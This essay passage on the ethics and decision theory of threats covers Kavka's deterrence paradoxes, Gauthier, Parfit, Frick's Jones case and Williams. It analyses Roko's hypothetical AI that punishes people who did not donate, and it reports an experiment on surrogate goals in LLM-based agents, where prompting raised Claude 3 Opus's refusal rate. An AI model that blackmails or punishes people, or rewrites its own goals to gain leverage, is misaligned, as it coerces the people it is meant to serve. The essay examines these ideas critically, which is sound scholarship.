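The calculation has the same form as Bob's in the example of the computer program that runs years after Alice's choice, but Bob counted only the 20 he would lose by punishing Alice. A utilitarian in his place would also count the 1,000 that Alice would lose, and so would need to be much surer that Alice would comply.

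These figures all apply before anyone has chosen. Once a particular person has refused, the 50 units no longer depend on what the utilitarian does to him. Punishing him does 100 units of harm and no good, unless it influences someone else. Courts that imprison thieves can cite the later thefts they prevent, but a utilitarian can't cite any such benefit if her threat was secret or the last she would ever make.

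### Kavka's paradoxes

Kavka discusses this change of position in the case of nuclear deterrence. He imagines a nation that believes only the threat of nuclear retaliation will prevent a rival from attacking it, and that a bluff would probably leak out. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race. The nation would then have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

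Kavka calls this a *special deterrent situation*. Intending to harm innocent people is probably the defender's only way to prevent a terrible injustice, and it is very likely to work. The punishment would do no more harm than the offence, at least roughly. A later version of *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* replaces this last condition with the requirement that a utilitarian calculation, using the relevant harms and probabilities, substantially favours having the intention. The inequality above expresses that calculation. Suppose that an attack would kill 100 million people and retaliation another 100 million, and that intending to retaliate would cut the chance of an attack from 50% to 1%. On average, the intention then prevents 49 million deaths and causes one million.

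Kavka assumes that when enough is at stake, one should do whatever has the highest expected utility. To make this easier to accept, he limits it to cases where people would otherwise probably suffer serious injustice, and where the act carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. He then derives three paradoxes:

1. It can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Philosophers usually assume that intending to do wrong is itself wrong, but this intention has effects of its own, and if it works, nobody ever carries it out.
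2. A rational and morally good agent can't form the intention. She knows that she would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate, and someone who is disposed to act against reasons that she accepts as conclusive is either irrational or not good. A vengeful agent can form it easily. Kavka describes the good agent as "a captive in the prison of his own virtue".
3. It can therefore be right for a good agent to try to corrupt herself, for example through a programme of re-education that would make her care more about revenge than about innocent lives.

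A defender could avoid the third paradox by handing control to a machine or to someone known to be vengeful. Kavka regards the defender's corrupted future self as another such agent, to use when the others are unavailable. He adds that most real defenders could bluff instead, so special deterrent situations are probably rare.

These paradoxes are especially awkward for utilitarians. A utilitarian has a duty to form the intention, but carrying it out would be wrong by her own standards. If she is rational, she knows she wouldn't carry it out, so she can't form it. Kavka thinks an act-utilitarian, who judges each act by its consequences, can accept the paradoxes as surprising truths. A rule-utilitarian, who judges acts by rules that do good overall, would face them too, because her rules would presumably require her to prevent a catastrophe when she can.

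A purely utilitarian threatener is least credible when her threat would be most useful, because her target can reason that she cares about innocent people and will still care about them after the attack.

### Gauthier's reply, and his retreat

David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it is rational to adopt an intention, it is rational to act on it. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, sets out Gauthier's argument for an agent whose only relevant preference is to minimise harm to everyone, which makes her nearly a utilitarian. On this argument, intending to retaliate is rational because it minimises expected harm. Since nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational, retaliating must be rational too, even though by then it does nothing but harm. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, takes a similar view of morality, holding that someone who makes a legitimate threat needs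 no separate justification for carrying it out.

In *Gauthier on Deterrence* (1986), Mark Vorobej uses Gauthier's own standard to reach the opposite conclusion. As MacIntosh explains, Vorobej grants that we should act on the most useful disposition, but points out that before an attack this is a willingness to retaliate, while afterwards it is an unwillingness to. Retaliation is then irrational by that standard, and if we can rationally intend only rational acts, so is intending to retaliate.

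Lewis rejects the assumption that forming the intention to retaliate and actually retaliating must be judged alike. They are separate actions, so the first can be right and the second wrong. He accepts that a soldier who sincerely intends to retaliate is both a benefactor of his country and someone prepared to commit a massacre, and sees no need to reach a single verdict on him. Lewis also thinks the paradox has nothing to do with the nuclear deterrence the United States actually practises.

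I think Lewis has the stronger position in this exchange, but his view doesn't help a utilitarian who wants to make a credible threat. He observes that to give yourself an intention, you have to give yourself a desire that will move you to act on it, and that this desire would conflict with your other desires. MacIntosh goes further and argues that an agent in this position should change her preferences. Retaliating would then be rational for her, because she would want to do it. But she would no longer be a utilitarian, because she would no longer care only about minimising harm.

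Gauthier later withdrew much of his defence of deterrence. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he proposes that it is rational to carry out a plan only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never committed yourself to it. He imagines two farmers who share a lane to the public road. The one who lives further along it decides to stop helping with repairs, because his neighbour will have to maintain the lane anyway. The neighbour threatens to let it fall into ruin. If the threat fails and he carries it out, he will be worse off than if he had never made it, because he will have lost a usable lane that he could have maintained alone. He therefore has no reason to carry out the threat, and if he knows this in advance, he can't sincerely make it.

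But Gauthier allows threats that form part of a successful policy. A firm that always retaliates when competitors cut their prices may lose money on one occasion and still do better than it would have without the policy. The same reasoning could apply to a utilitarian who threatens 1,000 people of the kind in the first row of the table. She gains 50,000 units of good from the extra compliance and does 40,000 units of harm by punishing 400 people. Even as she punishes the last of them, she can say that the world is better off than it would have been without the policy.

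Gauthier's test still rules out what he calls *apocalyptic* threats, which would bring disaster on the threatener if they failed. No earlier benefits could make up for carrying one out. The test therefore permits many small punishments but not Kavka's nuclear retaliation. Gauthier also suspects that threats would be pointless if everyone were fully rational, because rational targets would adopt a policy of resisting them.

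Parfit objects that the past benefits of a disposition give you no reason to act on it now. He imagines living on a desert island with someone who keeps trying to enslave him by threatening to set off a bomb. He makes himself disposed to ignore threats, and this once saves his life. Then, just as a rescue party lands on the beach, the other man has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit gives him a coconut. Parfit thinks it would be absurd to refuse and die because his disposition had been useful before. A utilitarian with 400 people to punish could similarly ask why she shouldn't spare the last one if nobody would know.

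This resembles the dispute about Fiona and the unlucky refuser. On Gauthier's earlier view, as in functional decision theory, the threatener should follow the policy that looked best at the start. Kavka, Lewis and Parfit separate the question of what sort of agent to be from that of what to do once the policy has failed.

### Would a benevolent AI punish people?

Roko described a future AI that would punish people who knew about threats to humanity but didn't give everything they could to reduce them. This threatener is supposed to be a utilitarian. Roko conceded that the punishment would be unjust, but called it an "oh-so-very utilitarian" kind of injustice.

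The AI is in a worse position than Kavka's defender, who can form an intention to retaliate while the attack can still be prevented. When the AI first runs, everyone it might punish has already complied or refused. As with Bob the computer program, the AI would consider the inequality only if it evaluated its policy as though those people had not yet chosen, as functional decision theory recommends.

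Roko's demand also makes the inequality hard to satisfy, because very few people would give up all their disposable income, even under threat. If 1% would, the policy can raise the probability of compliance by at most 0.01, and the AI would have to punish the other 99%. With the figures in the table, the policy would do at most 10 units of good and 99 units of harm. To satisfy the inequality, one person's compliance would have to do more than 99 times as much good as punishing one person does harm.

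Roko could reply that it might well be, since a donation could slightly increase the chance that humanity survives. With such stakes, even a very small rise in compliance would justify a great deal of punishment. But the AI's real policy must produce that rise. If people can't tell which future AIs would punish them, the AI is in the second row of the table and does harm without gaining compliance. If the prospect of punishment makes them oppose the AI, as it did Roko, the left side of the inequality is negative.

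Yudkowsky denied that an AI that did this would be friendly or utilitarian, because torture and blackmail are contrary to ordinary human values. He later wrote that it had been obvious to him that no AI guided by humanity's extrapolated wishes would do it. He and Roko seem to be talking about different AIs. On reflection, most people would probably not want an AI to torture anyone for failing to donate, so an AI built to respect their considered wishes would have a reason to refrain even if the inequality held. An AI that simply maximised total welfare would have no such reason, and it would still be utilitarian even though ordinary human values might condemn what it did.

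Roko was therefore right that utilitarianism contains no absolute rule against such punishments, but he didn't show that a utilitarian AI would find them worthwhile. Punishing people who can't read its program would almost certainly not be worthwhile. In his original reply, Yudkowsky added that a benevolent AI could cancel out the effects of anything people had done because of real blackmail, so that no other superintelligence would gain from the blackmail either.

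### Good gods, and gods who dislike wagers

The same inequality makes it hard to explain why a utilitarian God would send anyone to hell. If he can give everyone heaven without any loss, he doesn't need people to believe in order to save them. Belief might do some good on earth, but a God who wanted more people to believe could make his existence more obvious. If hell is endless, punishing even one unbeliever does infinite harm, all of it after that person's last chance to comply. A God who only wanted people to be as happy as possible would do better to save everyone, like Rescher's forgiving God, which would leave only the earthly part of the wager. He could still threaten hell as a bluff, but most believers would not consider such a God good.

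A good God might still punish unbelievers. Some people think justice requires punishment even when it benefits nobody. A God who agreed would have a reason to carry out the sentence after the unbeliever had died, as Kavka's vengeful agent would, though from a better motive. His *u* would be high and his *s* low, and a policy of refusing threats would make no difference to him. What someone should believe about hell therefore depends partly on whether she thinks a good God would be a utilitarian.

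According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William James observed that God might not give an infinite reward to people who try to believe only for the mercenary reasons that Pascal offers. George Schlesinger replies that the pleasure of salvation is of the most exalted kind, so wanting it is at worst a noble sort of greed. Pascal could add that his convert starts with a calculation but believes sincerely after years of masses and holy water. James's objection applies to that convert only if God judges people by how they came to believe.

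Even then, James's God doesn't make unbelief the better bet. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a God who rewards every believer, and a 3% chance of one who rewards only those who believe without calculating. Someone who believes because of the wager has a 2% chance of heaven, someone who believes without calculating has a 5% chance, and an unbeliever has none. The wager fails only if a god who prefers honest unbelievers to calculating believers is more probable than the gods who reward both kinds of believer.

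Saul Smilansky has argued for something close to this. Lebens and Statman (2023) reconstruct and reject his argument in *Religion, hypocrisy, and betting on secularity*. Smilansky argues that many people who say God severely punishes sin still sin regularly, so they are probably deceiving others or themselves. He compares two adulterers who both lie to their wives. The religious one also breaks commandments he claims to accept, and pretends to be devout. If God cares mostly about morality, he will judge the secular man less harshly, so the safest way to avoid God's anger is to live a secular life.

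Lebens and Statman answer that the God of the established religions cares about worship as well as morality. They add that if avoiding hypocrisy outweighed other moral requirements, open selfishness would be the safest way to live, because nobody could accuse an avowed egoist of failing to live up to her principles. Someone who became secular only to please God would also be a hypocrite, since she would be pretending to hold secular values. They cite a rabbinic maxim that it is better to do the right thing for the wrong reason than not to do it, because people who start with the wrong reason often come to act for the right one.

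The third of these objections also applies to a god who rewards honest doubt. If he wants people to follow the evidence, someone who doubts in order to be rewarded doesn't qualify, so the reward can't work as an ordinary incentive. You could still try to become an honest doubter by reading widely and spending time with skeptics, just as Pascal's convert tries to become an honest believer. Whether that would be enough depends on whether the god, like James's, cares how you began.

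### Promises need a motive too

A powerful being's motives matter when he promises a reward as well as when he threatens harm. A self-interested agent has as little reason to keep a promise once he has what he wanted as he has to carry out a threat once the target has refused. Gauthier gives the example of a farmer who wants his neighbour's help with his harvest next week and offers to help with the neighbour's the week after. The farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once his own crops are in, he has nothing to gain by keeping his word. The neighbour can see this and doesn't help him.

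Gauthier thinks the farmer should keep his promise, because he would still be better off than if he had harvested alone. Carrying out a failed threat doesn't meet this test. But Parfit argues that if you care only about yourself and can break a promise secretly, your earlier gain gives you no reason to keep it. Even on Gauthier's view, some useful promises aren't credible. Suppose that exchanging help has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to the farmer and a 20% chance of being worth nothing, while harvesting alone is worth 5. The exchange is worth 6.4 to him on average, so he would like to promise his help. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise will leave him worse off than harvesting alone, and by Gauthier's test he should break it. His neighbour gets 10 if he keeps his word and nothing if he doesn't, so helping him is worth only 8 to her on average. She refuses because working alone is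 worth 9, unless the farmer has a wider policy of keeping even unlucky promises.

Bostrom's mugger promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. A selfish mugger would have no reason to keep that promise once he had the wallet. A utilitarian mugger would want Pascal to have the happy days, but if nobody else lost anything by it, he would provide them whether or not Pascal had paid.

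## What the target cares about: self-interest, indifference and concern for everyone

Bostrom's mugger gets Pascal's wallet because Pascal wants more happy days of life. If Pascal had been content with an ordinary lifespan, the offer would have given him no reason to hand over his wallet, even if the mugger was honest. Likewise, a threat gives its target a reason to comply only if the target cares about what is threatened.

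Suppose the extortionist makes his usual threat to three householders: he will do 1,000 worth of damage to each one's house unless she pays him 100. Each thinks there is a 20% chance that he will do the damage if she refuses, and no chance if she pays. The first is indifferent to the damage, perhaps because she is about to pull the house down. The second cares only about her own welfare, and the third is a utilitarian. He then makes the same demand of each of them, but threatens to damage a stranger's house instead.

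| Target | Threat to her own house | Threat to a stranger's house |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to the damage | Refuses | Refuses |
| Self-interested | Pays | Refuses |
| Utilitarian | Pays | Pays |

The self-interested householder pays because the 20% chance of damage is above the usual threshold of 10%. The utilitarian has no such threshold if the money does the extortionist as much good as it would have done her. She should then pay to prevent even a 1% chance of damage, unless paying encourages more threats. Her threshold is higher if she has a better use for the money. If she would otherwise have given it to a charity that does five times as much good with it, paying wastes 400, and she should refuse unless the chance of damage is above 40%.

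A threatener also has far more ways to put pressure on a utilitarian than on a self-interested person. The utilitarian cares about harm to anyone, so the threatener can choose whichever harm is easiest for him to do. Yudkowsky's stranger threatens to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people whom his target will never meet, so his threat can work only on someone who cares about strangers.

### Jones and the twenty dollars

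A person can even threaten to harm himself. In *What we owe to hypocrites*, Frick (2016) describes Jones, a man with no friends or dependents. Jones comes to your door with a pistol and credibly threatens to shoot himself unless you pay him $20.

Frick presents this as a problem for *contractualism*, T. M. Scanlon's view that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Jones can hardly complain about a death that he could prevent by putting the gun down, so contractualism seems to let you refuse. Frick thinks you must pay, because a death is awful, $20 is trivial, and nothing else of comparable importance is at stake. He concludes that contractualists must adopt the consequentialist idea that an outcome can be bad in itself, whether or not anyone is entitled to complain about it.

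Frick's critics draw the opposite conclusion. They hold that nobody is obliged to pay Jones, and that the case therefore counts against utilitarianism. They assume that Jones is sane, doesn't need the $20 more than you do, and can still change his mind after you refuse. If he were ill or desperate, you might well have to pay. They also set aside prudent reasons for paying, such as not wanting a man to shoot himself on your doorstep. They admit that it is hard to imagine a sane person who is likely to carry out the threat.

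They vary the case to find out what makes the difference. In one version, Jones threatens to shoot Smith instead of himself. In another, Jones has locked himself into a bomb belt that may go off unless you feed a $20 bill into it, and he can no longer stop it. In a third, your neighbour says he will smash his expensive new car unless you mow his large lawn.

| Case | Can the threatener still prevent the harm? | Is the victim to blame for the danger? | Must you comply, on the critics' view? |
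|---|---|---|---|
| Jones threatens himself | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jones threatens Smith | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bomb belt | No | Yes | Yes |
| Neighbour's car | Yes | Yes | No |

Jones's control over the outcome doesn't excuse you from paying, because he also controls what happens to Smith. His blame for the danger doesn't excuse you either, because he is also to blame for the bomb belt. The critics think blame matters somewhat, since they would pay more to save Smith than to save Jones from his belt, but they don't think it justifies letting Jones die.

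Their explanation is that a rational person has a special responsibility to look after his own interests. Other people have to take over only when looking after himself involves real burdens or obstacles. Jones faces none, since all he has to do is not pull the trigger. Smith can't stop Jones, and Jones can't stop the belt. If Jones shoots himself and lies wounded on your doorstep, he can no longer look after himself, and you have to help him.

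The critics compare this to multiplying by zero. If Jones faces no obstacle, you have no duty to do what he asks, however terrible the harm and however small the request. They accept that you may therefore refuse to do a silly dance even if Jones will otherwise jump into water full of sharks. Most people will find this hard to believe. One could agree that Jones is mainly responsible for himself and still think that you should dance, because the burden on you is tiny and he may die. The neighbour's car is a better example for the critics, because he would lose only property. A utilitarian would apparently have to mow the lawn, since losing a new car is much worse than an afternoon's gardening.

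Self-responsibility also has limits when people threaten to harm themselves in protest, as prisoners do when they go on hunger strike. Lai (2026), in *Extortions, Threats To Self-Harm, and Resistance*, agrees that when an ordinary extortionist threatens to harm himself, the target often bears no responsibility for the harm. But injustice can make it unreasonably hard for people to look after themselves, and the target may already have a duty to do what the protesters demand. Lai argues that in such cases the target can share responsibility for what the protesters do to themselves.

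### Paying Jones and encouraging others

A utilitarian can reply that paying Jones will encourage more people to do what he did. The critics answer that we can suppose there is only one Jones and everyone knows he will never do it again. Utilitarianism then clearly requires you to pay, which the critics think is enough to cast doubt on it.

They also doubt that the reply works in more realistic cases. Thirty people might refuse Jones before he shot himself, and the $600 at stake is not worth a life. Refusing him may only send him to the next house. There would probably never be many people like Jones, because the scheme is dangerous as long as some people refuse to pay.

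Leaving the money aside, suppose that each refusal leads to a death with probability *u*. Suppose also that paying Jones encourages *k* more people to make such threats, that a fraction *r* of them are refused, and that refusing Jones encourages nobody. On average, refusing leads to *u* deaths and paying leads to *kru*, so refusing is better, as the reply requires, only if *kr* is more than 1. If one in ten later threats is refused, paying Jones would have to encourage more than ten of them for refusing to be better. If everyone else always pays, *r* is zero and paying Jones leads to no deaths, so a utilitarian should pay too, however many extortionists this creates, until the payments themselves become a serious burden.

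A rule-utilitarian would instead compare a rule of paying with a rule of refusing. If everyone knew that nobody paid, threatening suicide for money would be pointless as well as dangerous, and few people would try it. A public rule of paying would attract extortionists, perhaps until it did more harm than good. But the critics don't think it is clear which rule would be better overall. If Jones is the only person who will ever make such a threat, even a rule-utilitarian should probably pay him.

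The philosopher J. J. C. Smart defends act utilitarianism in *Utilitarianism* (1973), which he wrote with his opponent Bernard Williams. He objects to "rule worship", his term for following a rule when you know that breaking it would do more good. He also cites David Lyons's argument that rule utilitarianism leads back to act utilitarianism. If breaking a rule would do more good in some kind of case, then the best rule makes an exception for such cases.

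This is close to Parfit's objection to refusing to hand over a coconut because refusing threats has been useful in the past. But it overlooks that, when extortionists can predict their targets, an exception that does good once a threat has arrived may do harm by bringing the threat about. If your rule is to refuse unless the threat is secret and will never be repeated, you invite threats of that kind.

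A utilitarian who follows functional decision theory could refuse Jones for this reason, but only if Jones were an extraordinarily good predictor. Suppose that Jones's death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and that he is certain to carry out his threat. By the calculation used for the extortionist at the door, refusing is the better policy only if Jones mistakenly approaches fewer than about one in 50,000 of the people who would refuse. That calculation treats the $20 as lost, and a utilitarian has even less reason to refuse if the money is only transferred to someone else.

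### Institutions under threat

Sunstein (2025), in *Is Resistance Futile?*, thinks under act utilitarianism, giving in to real threats is often right as well. His examples include the law firms and universities that faced punishment from the Trump administration in 2025. A firm with an 80% chance of winning in court might still give in, because even if it won, it would have a powerful enemy. He also discusses the German physicists who stayed in their posts under Hitler. They regarded open protest as suicidal and didn't know what else they could do. The physicist Leo Szilard recalled that Germans kept asking what good it would do to resist. As early as 1931, he concluded that Hitler would come to power because nobody would resist him.

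A firm that thinks only of its own survival is self-interested, not utilitarian. A utilitarian firm would also consider the firms that the government will threaten next. But it could still decide to give in if it expected the other firms to give in too.

Sunstein (2026), in *Act Utilitarianism, Rule Utilitarianism, Rebellion, Resistance*, suggests that people may need a rule to solve this problem of collective action. Suppose a government threatens ten firms but can punish only two. Giving in costs a firm 300, and punishment costs it 1,000. A firm that refuses alone is certain to be punished and loses 1,000. If all ten refuse, each has a one in five chance of punishment and loses 200 on average. Refusing is better than giving in if at least seven firms refuse. A firm that calculates separately and expects the others to give in will give in too, whereas a shared rule of refusing could leave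 all ten better off. Sunstein warns that such a rule is not guaranteed to help. If the government could punish four firms, refusing would cost each of the ten 400 on average, and they would do better to give in.

### Responsibility for what other people do

In his half of the book with Smart, Williams explains why utilitarians are so exposed to threats. If all that matters is what happens, you are as responsible for what you fail to prevent as for what you do, even if it happens only because someone else chooses to do it. Williams calls this *negative responsibility*.

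In his best-known example, a traveller called Jim comes to a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty randomly chosen inhabitants as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as a guest, the privilege of shooting one of the captives. If Jim accepts, the others will go free, and if he declines, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. The captives beg Jim to accept.

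A utilitarian thinks Jim should obviously shoot. Williams agrees that he probably should, but denies that this is obvious and objects to how the utilitarian reaches the answer. Jim's refusal would not make Pedro shoot anyone. If the captain said that Jim had left him no alternative, he would be lying. Williams thinks we should ask how Pedro's plans affect Jim's decision, instead of how Jim affects the world through Pedro. A utilitarian has to treat other people's evil plans as facts, so those plans determine what he does as much as their good plans do. He may have to give up a commitment he has built his life on because someone else has arranged things so that giving it up produces the best total. Williams calls this an attack on his integrity.

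Jim is not facing extortion by the test that matters to Fiona. The soldiers were already going to shoot the captives when Jim arrived, and they would have done so even if the captain had known that he would refuse, so a policy of refusing such proposals would have saved nobody. Williams's complaint applies whether or not the other person is trying to influence you, though extortion strengthens it, because an extortionist forms his evil plan to control what you do.

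Williams's argument is less useful to someone who wants to keep her $20. Keeping $20 is central to few people's lives, and Williams agrees that Jim can't simply say that the shooting is none of his business. If Jones threatens to shoot Smith, nothing in the argument suggests that you may refuse to pay. The argument becomes relevant when you would have to give up something central to your life. Frick's critics give such an example, in which a childless couple threaten to kill themselves unless a single parent gives them her baby. If the child would be equally happy with them, a utilitarian might have to agree that she should give up the baby. Both Williams's argument and the critics' account of self-responsibility explain why she needn't.

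Utilitarians sometimes mention another bad effect of agreeing to such things: other people may follow your example. Williams points out that this matters only if they copy you by mistake in circumstances that are really different, since otherwise they would be doing the right thing too. The effect of paying an extortionist doesn't depend on a mistake, because other extortionists correctly conclude that you pay.

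### Making yourself indifferent

If a threat works only when its target cares about the harm, one defence is to stop caring about it. A householder who became indifferent to damage would have no reason to pay the extortionist, and he would have no reason to threaten her if he knew she was indifferent.

But she would also stop protecting her house from storms. With the original figures and a 20% chance of a storm each year, this would leave her 100 a year worse off on average, by her present standards. She pays the same amount each time an extortionist calls, so becoming indifferent is worthwhile only if it would save her from more than one such payment a year.

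*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* sets out when an artificial agent would have reason to change what it wants. The agent must expect the change to bring about more of what it wants now, it must care how others treat it, and they must be able to see at least partly what it wants. The last condition matters because an extortionist who doesn't notice that the householder has stopped caring about her windows will still threaten her and then break them, which she would have minded before she changed.

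This is a much more serious problem for a utilitarian. If she makes herself indifferent to strangers and the threatener doesn't notice, the strangers suffer. Even if he does notice, she will no longer help people who are in danger for other reasons. Like Kavka's good agent, who tries to become vengeful to deter an attack, she would have to give up the concern for others that led her to consider the change. If she wants the best outcome for everyone, she should make the change only if the threats she avoids would have done more harm than she would otherwise have prevented.

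She might try to keep her concern for strangers and add a strong dislike of giving in to blackmail. This restates a policy of refusal as a preference, and it requires her to define blackmail. The paper mentions a bargainer who won't accept less than $80 of a shared $100, which looks close to blackmail. It is hard to distinguish him from a bargainer who insists on $50, or from a barista who won't hand over a latte until you pay $3.95.

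### Surrogate goals

Another approach is to give an agent a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal meant to direct threats at something that the person it acts for doesn't care about. Suppose Bob lets an AI agent make decisions for his business, and Alice tells it that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob could make the agent care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, and she is as likely to get her way as before. If the agent refuses and she carries out her threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

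Suppose, as with the door, that the agent gives in 80% of the time, that giving in costs 100, and that a threat carried out does 1,000 worth of damage. Without a surrogate goal, Bob loses (0.8 × 100) + (0.2 × 1,000) = 280 on average. With one, he loses only 80 on average, and Alice does as well as before. A surrogate goal therefore prevents the damage that extortionists do when bargaining fails, which is also when a policy of refusal is most dangerous, but it doesn't stop them from taking Bob's money.

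The agent has to care about the two threats equally. If it cared less about burned money, Alice would keep threatening to run the advertisements, and if it cared more, she could get more out of it than before. The same paper on artificial agents that change their goals describes a riskier version. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible gives itself an enormous dislike of green ones, so that its enemies will try to hurt it by making green paperclips and thereby serve its original goal. But anyone who could make green paperclips would then have great power over it.

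Even when the agent cares equally about both threats, Alice has no positive reason to switch to the harmless one. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the agent could also be slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. The drawback is that if Alice doesn't notice the surrogate goal, the agent would respond differently to an ordinary threat. She also has to believe that the agent cares about burned money.

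Their experiment tested whether language models could treat the two kinds of threat alike. With GPT-4's help, they wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn its own money instead. They asked the models about each threat 20 times and compared how often the models gave in to each kind. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now well over two years old.

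They compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, taught the model to answer threats to burn money as it had answered the ordinary ones.
- A three-step method used separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat, and respond to the translation. At the last step the model didn't know that the real threat was harmless, so this could not make it less willing to give in.
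- The fourth method was the same, except that it used a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

| Method | How closely responses to the two kinds of threat matched | Change in behaviour when money might burn but nobody had made a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much less closely | Just over 5 percentage points if the model reasoned in writing first, and over 10 if not |
| Fine-tuning | Most closely | About 9 points |
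| Three steps | Almost as closely as with fine-tuning | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The last column matters because Bob doesn't want an agent that wastes his money trying to stop other people from burning theirs. Oesterheld and colleagues tested this on 1,216 further scenarios. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on general tests of ability, mostly because the model refused to answer more often, though GPT-4 did as well as before. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these tests. Overall, Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method, although GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many of the threats that they got usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

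The experiment tested only the target's side of the bargain. No threatener had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal or to switch to burning money. The models also had only two options, to give in or refuse. A real business might answer hostile advertisements with its own, a response that has no obvious equivalent when the threat is to burn money.

### Defences against wagers

These defences affect different parts of the expected-value calculation. Let *p* be the probability that refusing will cause some harm, *H* the size of the harm, and *w* how much you care about it, from 0 for complete indifference to 1 for full concern. The calculation counts *p* × *w* × *H* against refusing. A policy of refusing threats can lower *p*, but only if someone is responding to your policy. Indifference makes *w* zero, so the product is zero whatever determines *p*.

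| | Policy of refusing threats | Indifference to the outcome | Surrogate goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionist who predicts his targets well | Usually keeps him away | Removes your reason to pay, and keeps him away if he can see it | Makes his threat harmless if he accepts the substitute |
| Storm | No effect | You don't buy protection, and the storm is as likely as before | No effect |
| Hell, if it simply follows from unbelief | No effect | You have no reason to convert, but may still go to hell | No effect |
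| Bostrom's mugger | Does not apply to an offer | You keep your wallet | Nothing to redirect |

Indifference to a harm removes your reason to pay, whether that reason comes from a threat or a wager, but it doesn't prevent the harm. When the stakes are large enough, the indifference must also be complete. If you care about each stranger only a billionth as much as a utilitarian does, 3↑↑↑↑3 of them still outweigh your five dollars. If hell is infinitely bad, multiplying that badness by any concern above zero still gives an infinite result. You could instead cap your total concern, but that has the odd consequences that Beckstead and Thomas describe.

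Indifference must also last as long as the harm would. If a man doesn't care today what happens to him after death, his present wishes give him no reason to accept Pascal's wager. But if he ends up in hell, he will presumably care a great deal. Whether he should take that into account now depends on whether a rational person must give weight to wants he will have later but doesn't have yet.
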